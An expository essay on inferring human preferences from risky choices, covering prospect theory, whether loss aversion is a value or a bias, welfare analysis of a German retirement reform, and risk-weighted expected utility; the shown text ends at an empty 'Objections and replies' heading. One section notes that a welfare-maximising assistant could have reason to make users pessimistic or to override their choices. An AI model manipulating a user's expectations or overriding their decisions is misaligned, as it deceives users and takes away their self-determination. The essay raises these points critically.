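# Loss aversion and risk attitudes in preference inference: bias or genuine value

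## Inferring preferences from choices, and what prospect theory adds

Preference inference means working out what people want from their choices, demonstrations or ratings. Economists have long done this to predict how people would respond to unprecedented changes, such as a deep cut in a country's car tax. AI researchers took it up because specifying in advance what a robot or a language model should aim for is hard, and letting the system learn the aim from people is often easier. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that the two have converged on much the same mathematics. The largest published AI application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers traded distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

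Preferences are harder to infer from choices that involve risk. Many people turn down a 50-50 bet unless the possible win is about twice the possible loss, and a system that misinterprets the refusal can be badly wrong about what the person prefers.

### Reward functions and the Boltzmann rule

A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The learner observes only the person's behaviour, not these numbers, so it also needs a planner, an assumed process that turns the reward function into choices, including mistaken ones. Given a planner, the learner can work backwards to the reward functions that would have made the observed choices likely. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), particularly when the behaviour is a sequence of actions, such as a drive across town.

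The simplest planner always picks the option with the highest reward. It is also brittle, since a single slip by the person can rule out the true reward function altogether. Most work therefore uses a softer rule, known as the Boltzmann or softmax rule. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give for options with certain results, the probability that a person chooses option c is

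P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. For a comparison that means the two items on display. For a demonstration it means every course of action the person might have shown instead. The number β sets how closely choices follow reward: at β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. After each choice the learner applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it had given to each candidate reward function by the probability of the choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

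With only two options, A and B, the rule reduces to

P(A over B) = σ(β·(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

This pairwise form is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis of reward modelling. In this stage of training a language model, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to score answers so that differences in score predict the comparisons. With β = 1, a reward difference of 1 means people pick the better answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Under this model, an even split implies equal rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can also arise when one answer is much better but the difference is hard to notice.

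Both forms assume that choices track reward apart from noise. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, what looks like noise may be a person choosing perfectly well on considerations the observer cannot see. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, instead treat Boltzmann choice as an inability to optimise the true reward. On either account, the better of two options is the more likely choice for any β above zero, so a person who reliably picks the one with less reward does not fit the rule. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than the standard planners allow, and that learners that rely on these planners may draw unsound conclusions from real data.

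### Expected utility

When an option can lead to several outcomes, the learner needs a way to value the option as a whole. The standard answer is expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ)

In preference inference, u is usually the reward function. The general version of the Boltzmann rule in Jeon and colleagues includes this sum, because β multiplies the expected reward of each option.

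Probabilities enter the formula linearly, so raising the chance of a prize from 10% to 11% adds as much value as raising it from 99% to 100%. As usually applied to money, the theory also attaches utility to a person's final wealth, whatever they had before. Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), traces this use of final wealth to a 1738 essay by Daniel Bernoulli, who explained caution about risk by supposing that each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. If utility instead rises in a straight line with money, the person is risk neutral and values a gamble at its average payoff.

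### Cumulative prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose under risk. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised it into cumulative prospect theory. They offered it as a descriptive theory, not a normative one, so its formulas leave open whether people ought to choose this way.

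The first change concerns outcomes. People compare each outcome with a reference point, such as the status quo or an expectation, and treat it as a gain or a loss. If x is the change from the reference point, its value is

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ·(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

An exponent α below 1 means that people are less sensitive to each further dollar as they move away from the reference point in either direction. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. With λ = 2, a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size, so the curve has a kink at zero and is abruptly steeper on the loss side. Kahneman says the curve is not meant to cover losses large enough to threaten ruin.

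The second change concerns probabilities. In place of the probability p, the theory uses a weight w(p), which for gains is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The weighting function for losses, w⁻, has the same shape, with its own parameter δ in place of γ. When these parameters are somewhat below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. At Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of γ, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13 and a 95% chance gets only 0.79. The median participant in their experiment valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff. Overweighting small probabilities helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

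The word "cumulative" refers to how the weights combine when an option has many outcomes. The 1979 theory transformed each probability separately, which could make an option look better than another that was plainly superior to it. The 1992 version ranks the outcomes first. The weight on a gain is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better:

πᵢ = w⁺(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w⁺(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ)

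The outcomes are ordered from worst to best, so xₙ is the best. Losses are weighted the same way, but starting from the worst outcome. The value of the whole option is V = Σ πᵢ·v(xᵢ).

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die. A player who rolls an even number receives that many dollars, and a player who rolls an odd number pays that many. Each face has a probability of 1/6, or about 0.167. The $6 prize is the best outcome, so its weight is w⁺(1/6), which is about 0.24 at their estimate. The $4 prize gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), about 0.10, and the $2 prize gets slightly less. The $6 prize therefore has more weight than the other two prizes combined, although all three are equally likely.

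The parameter estimates come from a small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each and paid them a flat $25, so nobody won or lost money by choosing. A computer showed a gamble next to a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A few further problems mixed gains with losses. Asked how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median student needed $202; for a loss of $25 the figure was $61, and for a loss of $150 it was $280. Fitting the formulas to each student separately gave these medians:

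| Parameter | What it governs | Median estimate, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| α | curvature, for gains and for losses | 0.88 |
| λ | weight of losses relative to gains | 2.25 |
| γ | probability weighting for gains | 0.61 |
| δ | probability weighting for losses | 0.69 |

These figures are old and come from one group of students facing hypothetical stakes. Tversky and Kahneman trusted the general shape of the curves more than the numbers, but AI researchers still use the numbers to build simulated people.

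### A gamble to win $150 or lose $100

In his Nobel lecture Kahneman asks whether the reader would accept a 50% chance to win $150 with a 50% chance to lose $100, and remarks that there will be few takers. On average the gamble pays 0.5×150 − 0.5×100 = +$25, so a risk-neutral person would accept. Now take someone who values money linearly and weights probabilities correctly, but has λ = 2. For that person the gamble is worth

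0.5×150 − 0.5×2×100 = −25

Refusing is worth 0, so the person refuses. They would need a possible win of more than $200 to accept, very close to what the median student asked for in 1992. The full formula with all four estimates also gives a negative value, about −24 on its own curved scale, but it implies that the person would need a possible win of roughly $274. For a bet this simple, the simpler version fits the students' direct answers better and is much easier to follow.

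The reference point matters as much as λ. Kahneman's next problem offers a choice between losing $100 for certain and an even chance of winning $50 or losing $200. In terms of final wealth, this is the first problem with every amount $100 lower, and hardly anyone thinks a $100 difference in total wealth should change the answer. Yet most people now prefer the gamble. The same simple model reproduces the switch, because the sure loss is worth −2×100 = −200, while the gamble is worth 0.5×50 − 0.5×2×200 = −175. Kahneman also reports informal experiments in which he restated the original bet as a choice between owning one's present wealth W and an even chance of owning W − $100 or W + $150. When the options were not described as gains and losses, people mildly preferred the risky one.

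A learner that assumed risk neutrality would misread the original refusal. Suppose it starts with a 95% probability that the person wants money, with reward equal to dollars, and a 5% probability that the person is indifferent to money. If the person wants money, accepting is better by 25, so with β = 0.1 the chance of a refusal is 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 8%. If the person is indifferent, the chance is 50%. By Bayes' rule, one refusal lowers the probability that the person wants money from 95% to 74%, and a second refusal of the same bet lowers it to 30%. The learner now assigns a 70% probability to indifference, even though the person refused because losing $100 matters to them.

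A risk-neutral learner that instead assumed the person wants money would have to attribute the refusals to noise. It would then lower its estimate of β and give less weight to the person's other choices. If it also had to estimate the person's beliefs, it could infer that they put the chance of winning below 40%, the point at which the average payoff turns negative, even though they may know that the odds are even.

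A more flexible learner can drop the assumption that reward is linear in money while still computing expected reward. It will infer that losing $100 is worse than winning $150 is good, which fits the refusal. But it has to explain every departure from expected utility through the reward function, including those caused by how people weight probabilities. At the 1992 estimates, people give a 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 0.11. A learner that uses 0.05 instead will infer that the loss is more than twice as bad as the person considers it. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, raise this worry about robots that move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. In their simulations, learners that assumed expected utility chose worse actions for prospect-theory users than learners that estimated the prospect-theory parameters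 along with the reward. The users were synthetic, so the simulations don't test whether real people choose this way.

With the correct planner, a learner could predict that the person would refuse the $150/$100 gamble, but that would not settle whether the learner should take the gamble on their behalf. That depends on whether it should treat their caution about risk and the extra weight they give to losses as errors to correct or as part of what they want.

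## Loss aversion as value or as bias, and what turns on the answer

Take again the person with λ = 2 who refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. A learner that models people as a reward function and a planner can explain that refusal in two ways.

On the value reading, the extra weight on losses belongs to the reward function. If x is the change in dollars from the reference point, then

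r(x) = x for gains, and r(x) = λx for losses

and the planner simply picks the option with the higher expected reward. On the bias reading, the reward function has no loss term, so r(x) = x throughout. The fault lies in the planner, which multiplies every loss by λ before it compares the options, although losing $100 is only as bad for the person as winning $100 is good.

| | Value reading | Bias reading |
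|---|---|---|
| Reward from winning $150 | 150 | 150 |
| Reward from losing $100 | −200 | −100 |
| What the planner works out for accepting | −25 | −25 |
| What the person does | refuses | refuses |
| Actual expected reward of accepting | −25 | +25 |
| What an assistant should do for them | refuse | accept |

The two readings also predict the same behaviour for every other bet, because the planner compares the same numbers on both, whatever the stakes and odds. The predictions still match when choices are noisy. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.1, the person accepts this bet about 8% of the time on either reading. Watching more bets would therefore help a learner to estimate λ, but not to choose between the readings.

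Suppose an assistant bets for a person, and the possible loss is $100. If the possible win is above $200, the assistant should accept whether the person's loss aversion is a value or a bias. If the possible win is below $100, it should refuse in either case. For any win in between, the right decision depends on whether the loss aversion is a value or a bias.

Economists know a more general version of this problem. In *Rationalizations and mistakes*, Goldin and Reck (2018) observe that a modeller can often make odd behaviour look rational by adding a penalty to the person's utility function. The penalty may represent a real loss of welfare or be only a convenient modelling device.

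### What behaviour alone cannot show

The ambiguity goes well beyond these two readings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Preferring the simplest planner-reward pair doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever they do. In another, they want nothing at all and act as they do regardless. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair also gives a pair that is about as complex, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and reliably chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity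 by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and their proofs hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argued, but did not prove, that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones.

To get further, a learner needs a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational choice. It cannot get this belief from observation. For example, the assumption that people usually prefer more money to less rules out the possibility that someone secretly wants to lose. But loss aversion could still be either a bias or a genuine value. Choosing between these readings requires a narrower assumption, such as that a loss matters only because of the money lost, or that having less than before is bad in itself.

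People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often the same ones. Armstrong's post *Three anchorings* illustrates this with three reasons for paying different prices for chocolates. If buyers offer more because they have just been thinking about a high number, almost everyone calls it a bias. If they offer more because the chocolates taste better, almost everyone calls it a preference. If they offer less because the seller is rude, people disagree, since rudeness doesn't affect the chocolates but may be a fair reason to care where one buys them. Armstrong hopes that AI systems could learn to draw these distinctions from the models people have of themselves and others. That would help most where people agree, but they seem to disagree about loss aversion, much as they do about the rude seller.

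A system that interacts with its user can do more than observe their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who repeatedly choose among options with unknown chances of success and learn from the results. If a user notices only half of all successes, an option that works 80% of the time looks to them like one that works 40% of the time. They behave exactly like an unbiased user in a world where every option works half as often, so an observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess whether they are biased.

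Intervention helped detect another fault, confirmation bias, in which users discount bad results more heavily the more they already trust an option. When the observer made a trusted option fail repeatedly, unbiased users gave it up while biased users kept choosing it. Sixteen forced failures separated the two groups almost completely. The same test cannot identify the user who misses half of all successes. Biechy and colleagues warn that so many failures would be far too disruptive in practice, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

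They did not model risk preferences, and their method would not show whether loss aversion is a value or a bias. Forced failures work because the two kinds of user respond to them differently, but the value and bias readings predict the same response to every bet, including any a system might stage. An intervention could still expose a mistaken belief, such as a wrong idea of the odds, and so rule out one rival explanation of a refusal. It could not show whether a person gives the right weight to a loss they correctly foresee.

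### Welfare under either judgment

Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, do not try to settle the question. They carry both answers through the same calculation and see where the conclusions differ. In their model a person divides an income between some amount x of a good and money y for everything else. The person's choices maximise

u(x) + y + v(x, r)

where r is the reference point and v is the extra payoff from comparing x with it. Welfare is

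u(x) + y + π·v(x, r)

The parameter π represents the normative judgment, with π = 1 treating loss aversion as a value and π = 0 treating it as a bias. The analyst has to choose π because both settings fit the choice data equally well.

The simplest version, which Reck and Seibold call simple loss aversion, sets v to zero when x is at or above the reference point r and to −Λ(r − x) when x is below it. Λ is the extra disutility of each missing unit. In the earlier gamble, where λ = 2, the extra disutility of each lost dollar is λ − 1 = 1. Unlike in that gamble, people in this model know exactly what they will get.

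A policy can affect welfare directly, with the person's choice unchanged, or by changing the choice. For small changes, Reck and Seibold show that the second route, the behavioural effect, matters to the person only on the bias reading. Someone who already chooses what is best for them is close to indifferent between slightly more and slightly less, so a small shift costs them almost nothing. Someone who buys too much out of a misplaced fear of loss gains by buying a little less. For a small rise in the reference point, the change in welfare is

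π·v_r − (1 − π)·v_x·x_r

where a subscript means a rate of change: x_r, for example, is how fast the chosen amount rises with r. The first term is the direct effect and the second the behavioural effect. For a small rise in the price p, it is

−x − (1 − π)·v_x·x_p

Here the direct effect, −x, is the higher bill, which hurts on both readings. People who stop exactly at the reference point need separate treatment because utility has a kink there, but a change in r has the same effect on their welfare on both readings.

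Under simple loss aversion, a lower reference point never makes a person worse off. It shrinks their losses if loss aversion is a genuine value, and it reduces their urge to buy too much if loss aversion is a bias. A price rise also discourages buying, but that benefits the person only if they were buying too much. A tax meant to correct loss-averse behaviour therefore makes sense only if loss aversion is a bias.

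### Retirement at 65 in Germany

Reck and Seibold apply the model to administrative records of German workers born in 1946. Official letters and information described 65 as the normal retirement age, and these workers were about 30 times more likely to retire in the month they reached it than the smooth pattern around that month would predict. Financial incentives don't explain the spike, because for most of them each year of delay raised the pension by 3.6% before 65 and by 6% after it, which gave them a reason not to retire exactly at 65.

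The model's explanation is that workers treat retirement after the normal age as a loss of leisure. Reck and Seibold estimate the extra cost at 46% of gross pay for each month worked past that age, or about €1,100 a month at the average wage in the data. They then simulate two reforms. One raises the normal retirement age from 65 to 66, which lowers the reference point for leisure because workers then expect a year less of it. The other keeps the normal age at 65 but raises the yearly bonus for working longer from 6% to 10.4%. They chose this bonus so that both reforms delay retirement by an average of 4.5 months.

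| Effect per worker, in euros | Normal age raised to 66 | Bonus raised to 10.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Worker's lifetime consumption | +4,230 | +12,147 |
| Effort of working longer | −2,950 | −2,187 |
| **Total on the bias reading** | **+7,638** | **+8,219** |
| Added sense of loss from working longer | −6,835 | −8,743 |
| Relief from the later reference age | +7,946 | 0 |
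| **Total on the value reading** | **+8,749** | **−523** |

The value reading adds the two loss-related rows to the bias total. A worker who would retire at 65 and a half without loss aversion may stop at the normal age of 65 because working past it would feel like a loss. If a reform raises the normal age to 66, they work the additional six months. On the bias reading, the reform corrects a mistake, while on the value reading it lets the worker stay on without a sense of loss and reduces the loss felt by colleagues who were already working past 65.

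The bonus leads people to work past an unchanged normal retirement age. If loss aversion is a bias, the loss they feel doesn't count, and the reform gives them higher income for a modest amount of extra effort. If it is a genuine value, that loss is real and outweighs all the reform's benefits. In the 2023 working version of their paper, Reck and Seibold put the best bonus at 20.4% a year on the bias reading and 7.8% on the value reading. The lower figure is roughly what would fairly compensate workers for the pension payments they give up by waiting.

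The totals include public finances, which matters when applying the result to a personal assistant. The larger bonus benefits the worker on both readings, by €9,960 on one and €1,217 on the other. The overall sign changes because the pension system must also pay for the bonus. Raising the normal retirement age can do the reverse, leaving the worker worse off and the pension system better off. In practice, such reforms often cut pensions for people who retire before the new age. When Reck and Seibold include that cut, the totals stay the same, but the average worker is €2,379 worse off on the bias reading and €1,268 worse off on the value reading.

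The agreement about reference points also depends on the form of loss aversion. Workers may also treat income below some level as a loss, and a later normal age raises the income they expect. With both kinds of loss in the model, raising the age to 66 still brings a total gain of €7,630 on the bias reading and €2,713 on the value reading. But on the value reading, workers themselves lose €4,973 even without a pension cut, according to Reck and Seibold's supplemental appendix. The result also assumes that each further unit of loss hurts as much as the last, unlike in the 1992 version of prospect theory. And people could make the same choices because they undervalue gains rather than overweight losses, in which case a higher reference point would be better. Reck and Seibold consider this less likely, given psychological and neurological evidence that losses drive the pattern.

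### Assistants that shape expectations

Like governments, AI assistants can move reference points. They can do this by telling users what to expect. Suppose someone hopes to sell a car for $5,000 and the best offer is $4,800. With λ = 2, the $200 shortfall carries an extra loss equivalent to $200. On the value reading, an assistant can remove that extra loss by persuading the user beforehand to expect $4,800, even though the price is the same. On the bias reading, the feeling of shortfall does not count, but a disappointed seller may turn down a good offer, and lower expectations make that less likely.

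Whether loss aversion is a value or a bias, an assistant that maximises welfare as Reck and Seibold define it could therefore have a reason to make its user pessimistic. This inference rests on a model that treats outcomes as certain and leaves out honesty, trust and the plans people build on their expectations. The conclusion looks wrong as advice because of those omissions. Designers could require honest forecasts, or judge each outcome against what the user expected before the assistant spoke. Under the second rule, the car sale would remain a $200 shortfall whatever the assistant said. That rule would not help if loss aversion is a bias, because the benefit then comes from changing what the user does.

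Treating loss aversion as a bias also gives an assistant a reason to take decisions away from its user. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system maximising the reward of someone it considers irrational can do better by overriding that person's choices. They acknowledge that their model cannot represent self-determination. Accepting the $150 gamble for a user who would have refused it is a mild case of such overriding.

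### Partly a value, partly a bias

The two readings are the ends of a range. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2022) study default options, such as the pension contribution an employer deducts unless the employee picks another. Employees behave as if opting out were a burden, and π, which can take any value from 0 to 1, is the share of that apparent burden that really reduces their welfare. For someone who dislikes paperwork but also overestimates how much of it there will be, π is somewhere between 0 and 1. Goldin and Reck likewise allow that people's reluctance to give up what they already own may be a value, a bias or partly each.

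Loss aversion can be mixed for a similar reason. A person may be right that losing $100 will hurt more than winning $100 will please, but wrong about how much more. The weight on losses that counts for their welfare is then 1 + π(λ − 1). With λ = 2, accepting the original gamble is worth

0.5×150 − 0.5×(1 + π)×100 = 25 − 50π

An assistant should accept the bet if π is below one half. If the possible win were $190, it should accept for any π below 0.9, and if the win were $110, only for π below 0.1. A rough estimate of π is often enough to decide.

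The threshold can be far from 50%. In the American firm whose pension plan Goldin and Reck examined, it was 8% of the apparent cost of opting out, or about $160 for the median employee. The best policy was to make employees choose a contribution themselves if the real cost was lower than that, and to set the default that the fewest people would opt out of if it was higher. A mistake could be serious, since forcing everyone to choose is the worst policy when the costs are mostly real. The apparent cost can be estimated from choices, but Goldin and Reck find it hard to imagine a convincing test of how much of it is real.

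A system may also be unsure which reading is right. If it assigns probability q to the value reading and 1 − q to the bias reading, the expected value of accepting the gamble is 25 − 50q, the same formula with q in place of π. A stricter rule is to prefer one option to another only if it is better on both readings. Reck and Seibold link this rule to a welfare criterion that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009. The rule doesn't require a guess about π, but it can't rank accepting against refusing an even bet with a $100 loss when the possible win is between $100 and $200.

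### Proposed tests

Tests that distinguish the two readings use evidence beyond the original choice, and each relies on its own normative assumption. The simplest is to describe the same outcomes differently. In Kahneman's informal experiments, people mildly preferred the risky option once he described it in terms of total wealth. If wording shouldn't matter, at least one of their answers was a mistake, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. A defender of the value reading can reply that the wording changed what people compared the outcome with, and that the comparison is part of what they care about.

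Another approach is to explain the pattern to the person and ask whether they want to keep it. This lets the person decide, but their considered judgment may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed people's assessments of their own values, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An assistant that presents the arguments and records the answer could unintentionally influence that answer.

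Researchers can also compare the weight of a loss in a decision with how bad the loss feels when it happens, which economists call its experienced utility. If a person with λ = 2 finds that losing $100 feels one and a half times as intense as winning $100, half of the extra weight was justified, and π is 0.5. Some studies that Reck and Seibold cite suggest that people overestimate future pain, while others suggest that the pain is real. The test also assumes that only feelings matter, but a parent who refuses to gamble with the rent money may care about keeping the home, no matter how well they would cope with losing it.

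The least controversial test is whether the person understood the bet they refused. They may have misjudged the odds, doubted that the bet was fair or overlooked part of the offer. If they accept after someone explains the terms, their refusal was not good evidence of loss aversion. If they still refuse, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, but the extra weight they put on losses could be either a value or a bias.

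## Three things "risk aversion" can mean

The person who refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 need not be loss averse. An extra dollar may matter less to them the more money they have. They may value every dollar equally but prefer not to leave the result to chance. Or they may give the chance of winning less weight than its 50% probability warrants. Economists usually call someone risk averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble that pays the same on average, and this definition covers all three cases.

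The shared name causes confusion. *Terminal Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called risk aversion a bias for anyone whose goals don't include avoiding risk, and compared it to how chess programs guard against the worst case. A commenter objected that the term only describes how utility relates to money. Losing $100,000 would ruin someone who has no more than that, so insuring their home makes sense. The post and the commenter could both be right, because they used the term to mean different things.

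### Diminishing marginal value

A logarithmic curve is a standard way to express Bernoulli's idea of diminishing marginal utility. With logarithmic utility, a person with total wealth W refuses the gamble if

½·ln(W + 150) + ½·ln(W − 100) < ln W

This is the same as (W + 150)(W − 100) < W², which holds only if W is below $300. A person with $20,000 would risk $100 for any possible win above about $100.50.

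A more sharply bent curve can produce the refusal at higher levels of wealth, but it has absurd consequences, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 with his calibration theorem. Suppose someone refuses the $150/$100 gamble at every level of wealth, solely because of diminishing marginal utility. Let one unit be the utility they would lose if they lost $100.

Because they refuse, winning $150 is worth at most one unit. They would refuse again after winning $150, so a second $150 is worth no more than the last $100 they won. That $100 is worth at most two-thirds of the first $150. Each further $150 is worth at most two-thirds of the one before, so any gain, however large, is worth at most 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 units.

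Utility falls faster as losses mount. Losing the first $100 lowers it by one unit, and losing the second lowers it by at least as much. The person would still refuse the gamble after losing $200, so losing a third $100 must lower utility by at least as much as winning $150 would raise it. At that lower level of wealth, $150 is worth at least 1.5 units. Losing $300 therefore lowers utility by at least 3.5 units, and the person must refuse an even chance of losing $300 or winning any amount, however large.

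In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak quotes Rabin's result that someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse to risk $1,000 at the same odds for any prize. A similar result holds even if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2017) gives an example from Rabin in which a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever they have less than $300,000. At $290,000, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion.

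Hardly anyone is that cautious, so diminishing marginal utility of wealth cannot be the main reason people refuse small bets. The theorem assumes that utility depends on final wealth. Models of loss aversion drop that assumption, and Rabin thought loss aversion was part of the correct explanation.

When an extra dollar matters less to someone the more they have, their caution about bets reflects what they value. Buchak's example is Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. She prefers $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100, and an assistant has no mistake to correct. But a learner that explained every refused small bet by the declining value of extra money would predict that its user will also turn down excellent large bets.

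### The Cookie Monster

Buchak contrasts Alice with Bob, who gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first but would still rather have $50 for certain. Philosophers call his caution "pure" risk aversion because it does not come from valuing each extra dollar less than the last.

Thoma (2023) gives a cleaner case in *Merely Means Paternalist?*. The Cookie Monster desires and enjoys every cookie equally, however many he has eaten. Offered 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100, he takes the 47. He would switch to the gamble only if the sure offer fell below 45. His cousin, the Cookie Aficionado, values cookies as he does but takes the gamble unless the sure offer is at least 50.

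The Cookie Monster can still satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory. These are consistency conditions on preferences, such as preferring A to C if one prefers A to B and B to C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is usually found by offering gambles. If 0 cookies have a utility of 0 and 100 cookies have a utility of 1, then 45 cookies must have a utility of 0.5, because the Cookie Monster is indifferent between 45 cookies and an even chance of 0 or 100. The curve u(n) = (n/100)^0.87 fits, and it gives 47 cookies a utility of about 0.52, which is more than the gamble's 0.5.

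On this curve, the first 45 cookies count for as much as the remaining 55, although he values them all equally. The method builds the curve from his choices between gambles, so it also reflects his caution. The axioms guarantee that the curve describes his choices, but not that it measures how much he values cookies.

This would not matter if utility were only a convenient summary of choices, as some economists hold. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that a summary is not enough to explain choices or advise people, and preference inference aims to do both. Suppose a system fits expected utility to both cousins and then divides 100 cookies between them to maximise their total utility. It will give the Cookie Monster about 34 and his cousin about 66, because it treats his caution as a smaller appetite.

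An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. Stefánsson and Bradley retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who won't trade his one copy of a favourite book for an even chance of having none or three. An analyst concludes that he is risk averse, but the gambler is used to taking risks and has almost no use for a second or third copy.

Researchers can measure how much people value outcomes without using gambles, by asking how strongly they prefer one sure outcome to another. Thoma reports that these judgments differ systematically from the utilities inferred from gambles when expected utility is assumed. We would expect this difference if something besides the value of outcomes affects risky choices.

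Thoma thinks the Cookie Monster isn't making a mistake. The cousins pursue the same aim in different ways, and she thinks both ways are rational within limits. She later uses this point to argue against attempts to correct people's choices. Her argument rests on an intuition that is strongest for a single choice. If he faced the same offer a thousand times, gambling every time would have about a 97% chance of getting him more cookies. It would be harder to defend someone who knew this and still refused.

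### Probability weighting

Now suppose the person who refuses the $150/$100 gamble values money linearly and is not loss averse. If they give the better outcome a weight of w and the worse one a weight of 1 − w, the gamble is worth

150w − 100(1 − w) = 250w − 100

They refuse if w is below 0.4. The 1992 estimate for gains puts the weight of a 50% chance at about 0.42, which is slightly too high to make them refuse without loss aversion.

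A weight of 0.3 makes a person equally cautious at every scale. They want a possible win of at least 2.3 times the possible loss, whether the loss is $100 or $10,000, so turning down this bet does not commit them to Rabin's absurd refusals. But weighting does not avoid the problem in general. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to theories that abandon expected utility.

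A low weight may reflect a mistaken belief. If the person thinks the coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, they will refuse to bet on heads but agree to bet on tails. Telling them the true odds should correct this. Someone who instead gives a low weight to the better outcome, whichever it is, will refuse both bets while agreeing that the coin is fair.

This second person may still be making a mistake. People who treat a 95% chance as if it were much lower may know the number but fail to appreciate how good the odds are. Or they may have decided that the worse outcome deserves more attention. Thoma notes that both interpretations have defenders, and the same weights describe both. A learner that has estimated w therefore still has to find out whether the person would endorse it.

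### Buchak's theory and the Allais choices

Buchak interprets such weights as a rational policy. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a person has utilities, probabilities and a risk function r. If a gamble gives the better outcome x₂ with probability p and otherwise the worse outcome x₁, its value is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

The person starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. The function r goes from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1 and never falls. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which makes the $150/$100 gamble worth −100 + 0.25×250 = −37.5 if utility is linear in money.

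With more outcomes, ordered from worst to best, the formula adds each improvement in turn:

REU = u(x₁) + Σⱼ₌₂ⁿ r(pⱼ + … + pₙ)·[u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁)]

A gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼ has an average payoff of $2, but with r(p) = p² and linear utility it is worth only 1 + 0.25×1 + 0.0625×2 = 1.375. Cumulative prospect theory ranks outcomes in much the same way, but Buchak's theory has no reference point, and she offers it as an account of rational choice. In her view, r describes how someone pursues their aims, and in particular how willing they are to give up a secure minimum for the chance of something better. She counts it as neither a belief nor a desire.

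Her case draws on a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 tickets at random, and each gamble pays as follows:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer A to B, because the prize is much larger and the chance of winning only slightly smaller. They also prefer D to C, because D makes them a millionaire for certain. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring A to B requires

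0.10·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m)

while preferring D to C requires u($1m) > 0.89·u($1m) + 0.10·u($5m), or

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m)

The two requirements contradict each other whatever the utilities are. Buchak's theory permits both preferences. Suppose that r(p) = p² and that the utilities of $1 million and $5 million are 1 and 2. Then A is worth 0.02 and B only 0.0121, while D is worth 1 and C about 0.99. In this theory, raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% counts for more than raising it from 10% to 11%.

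### Objections and replies

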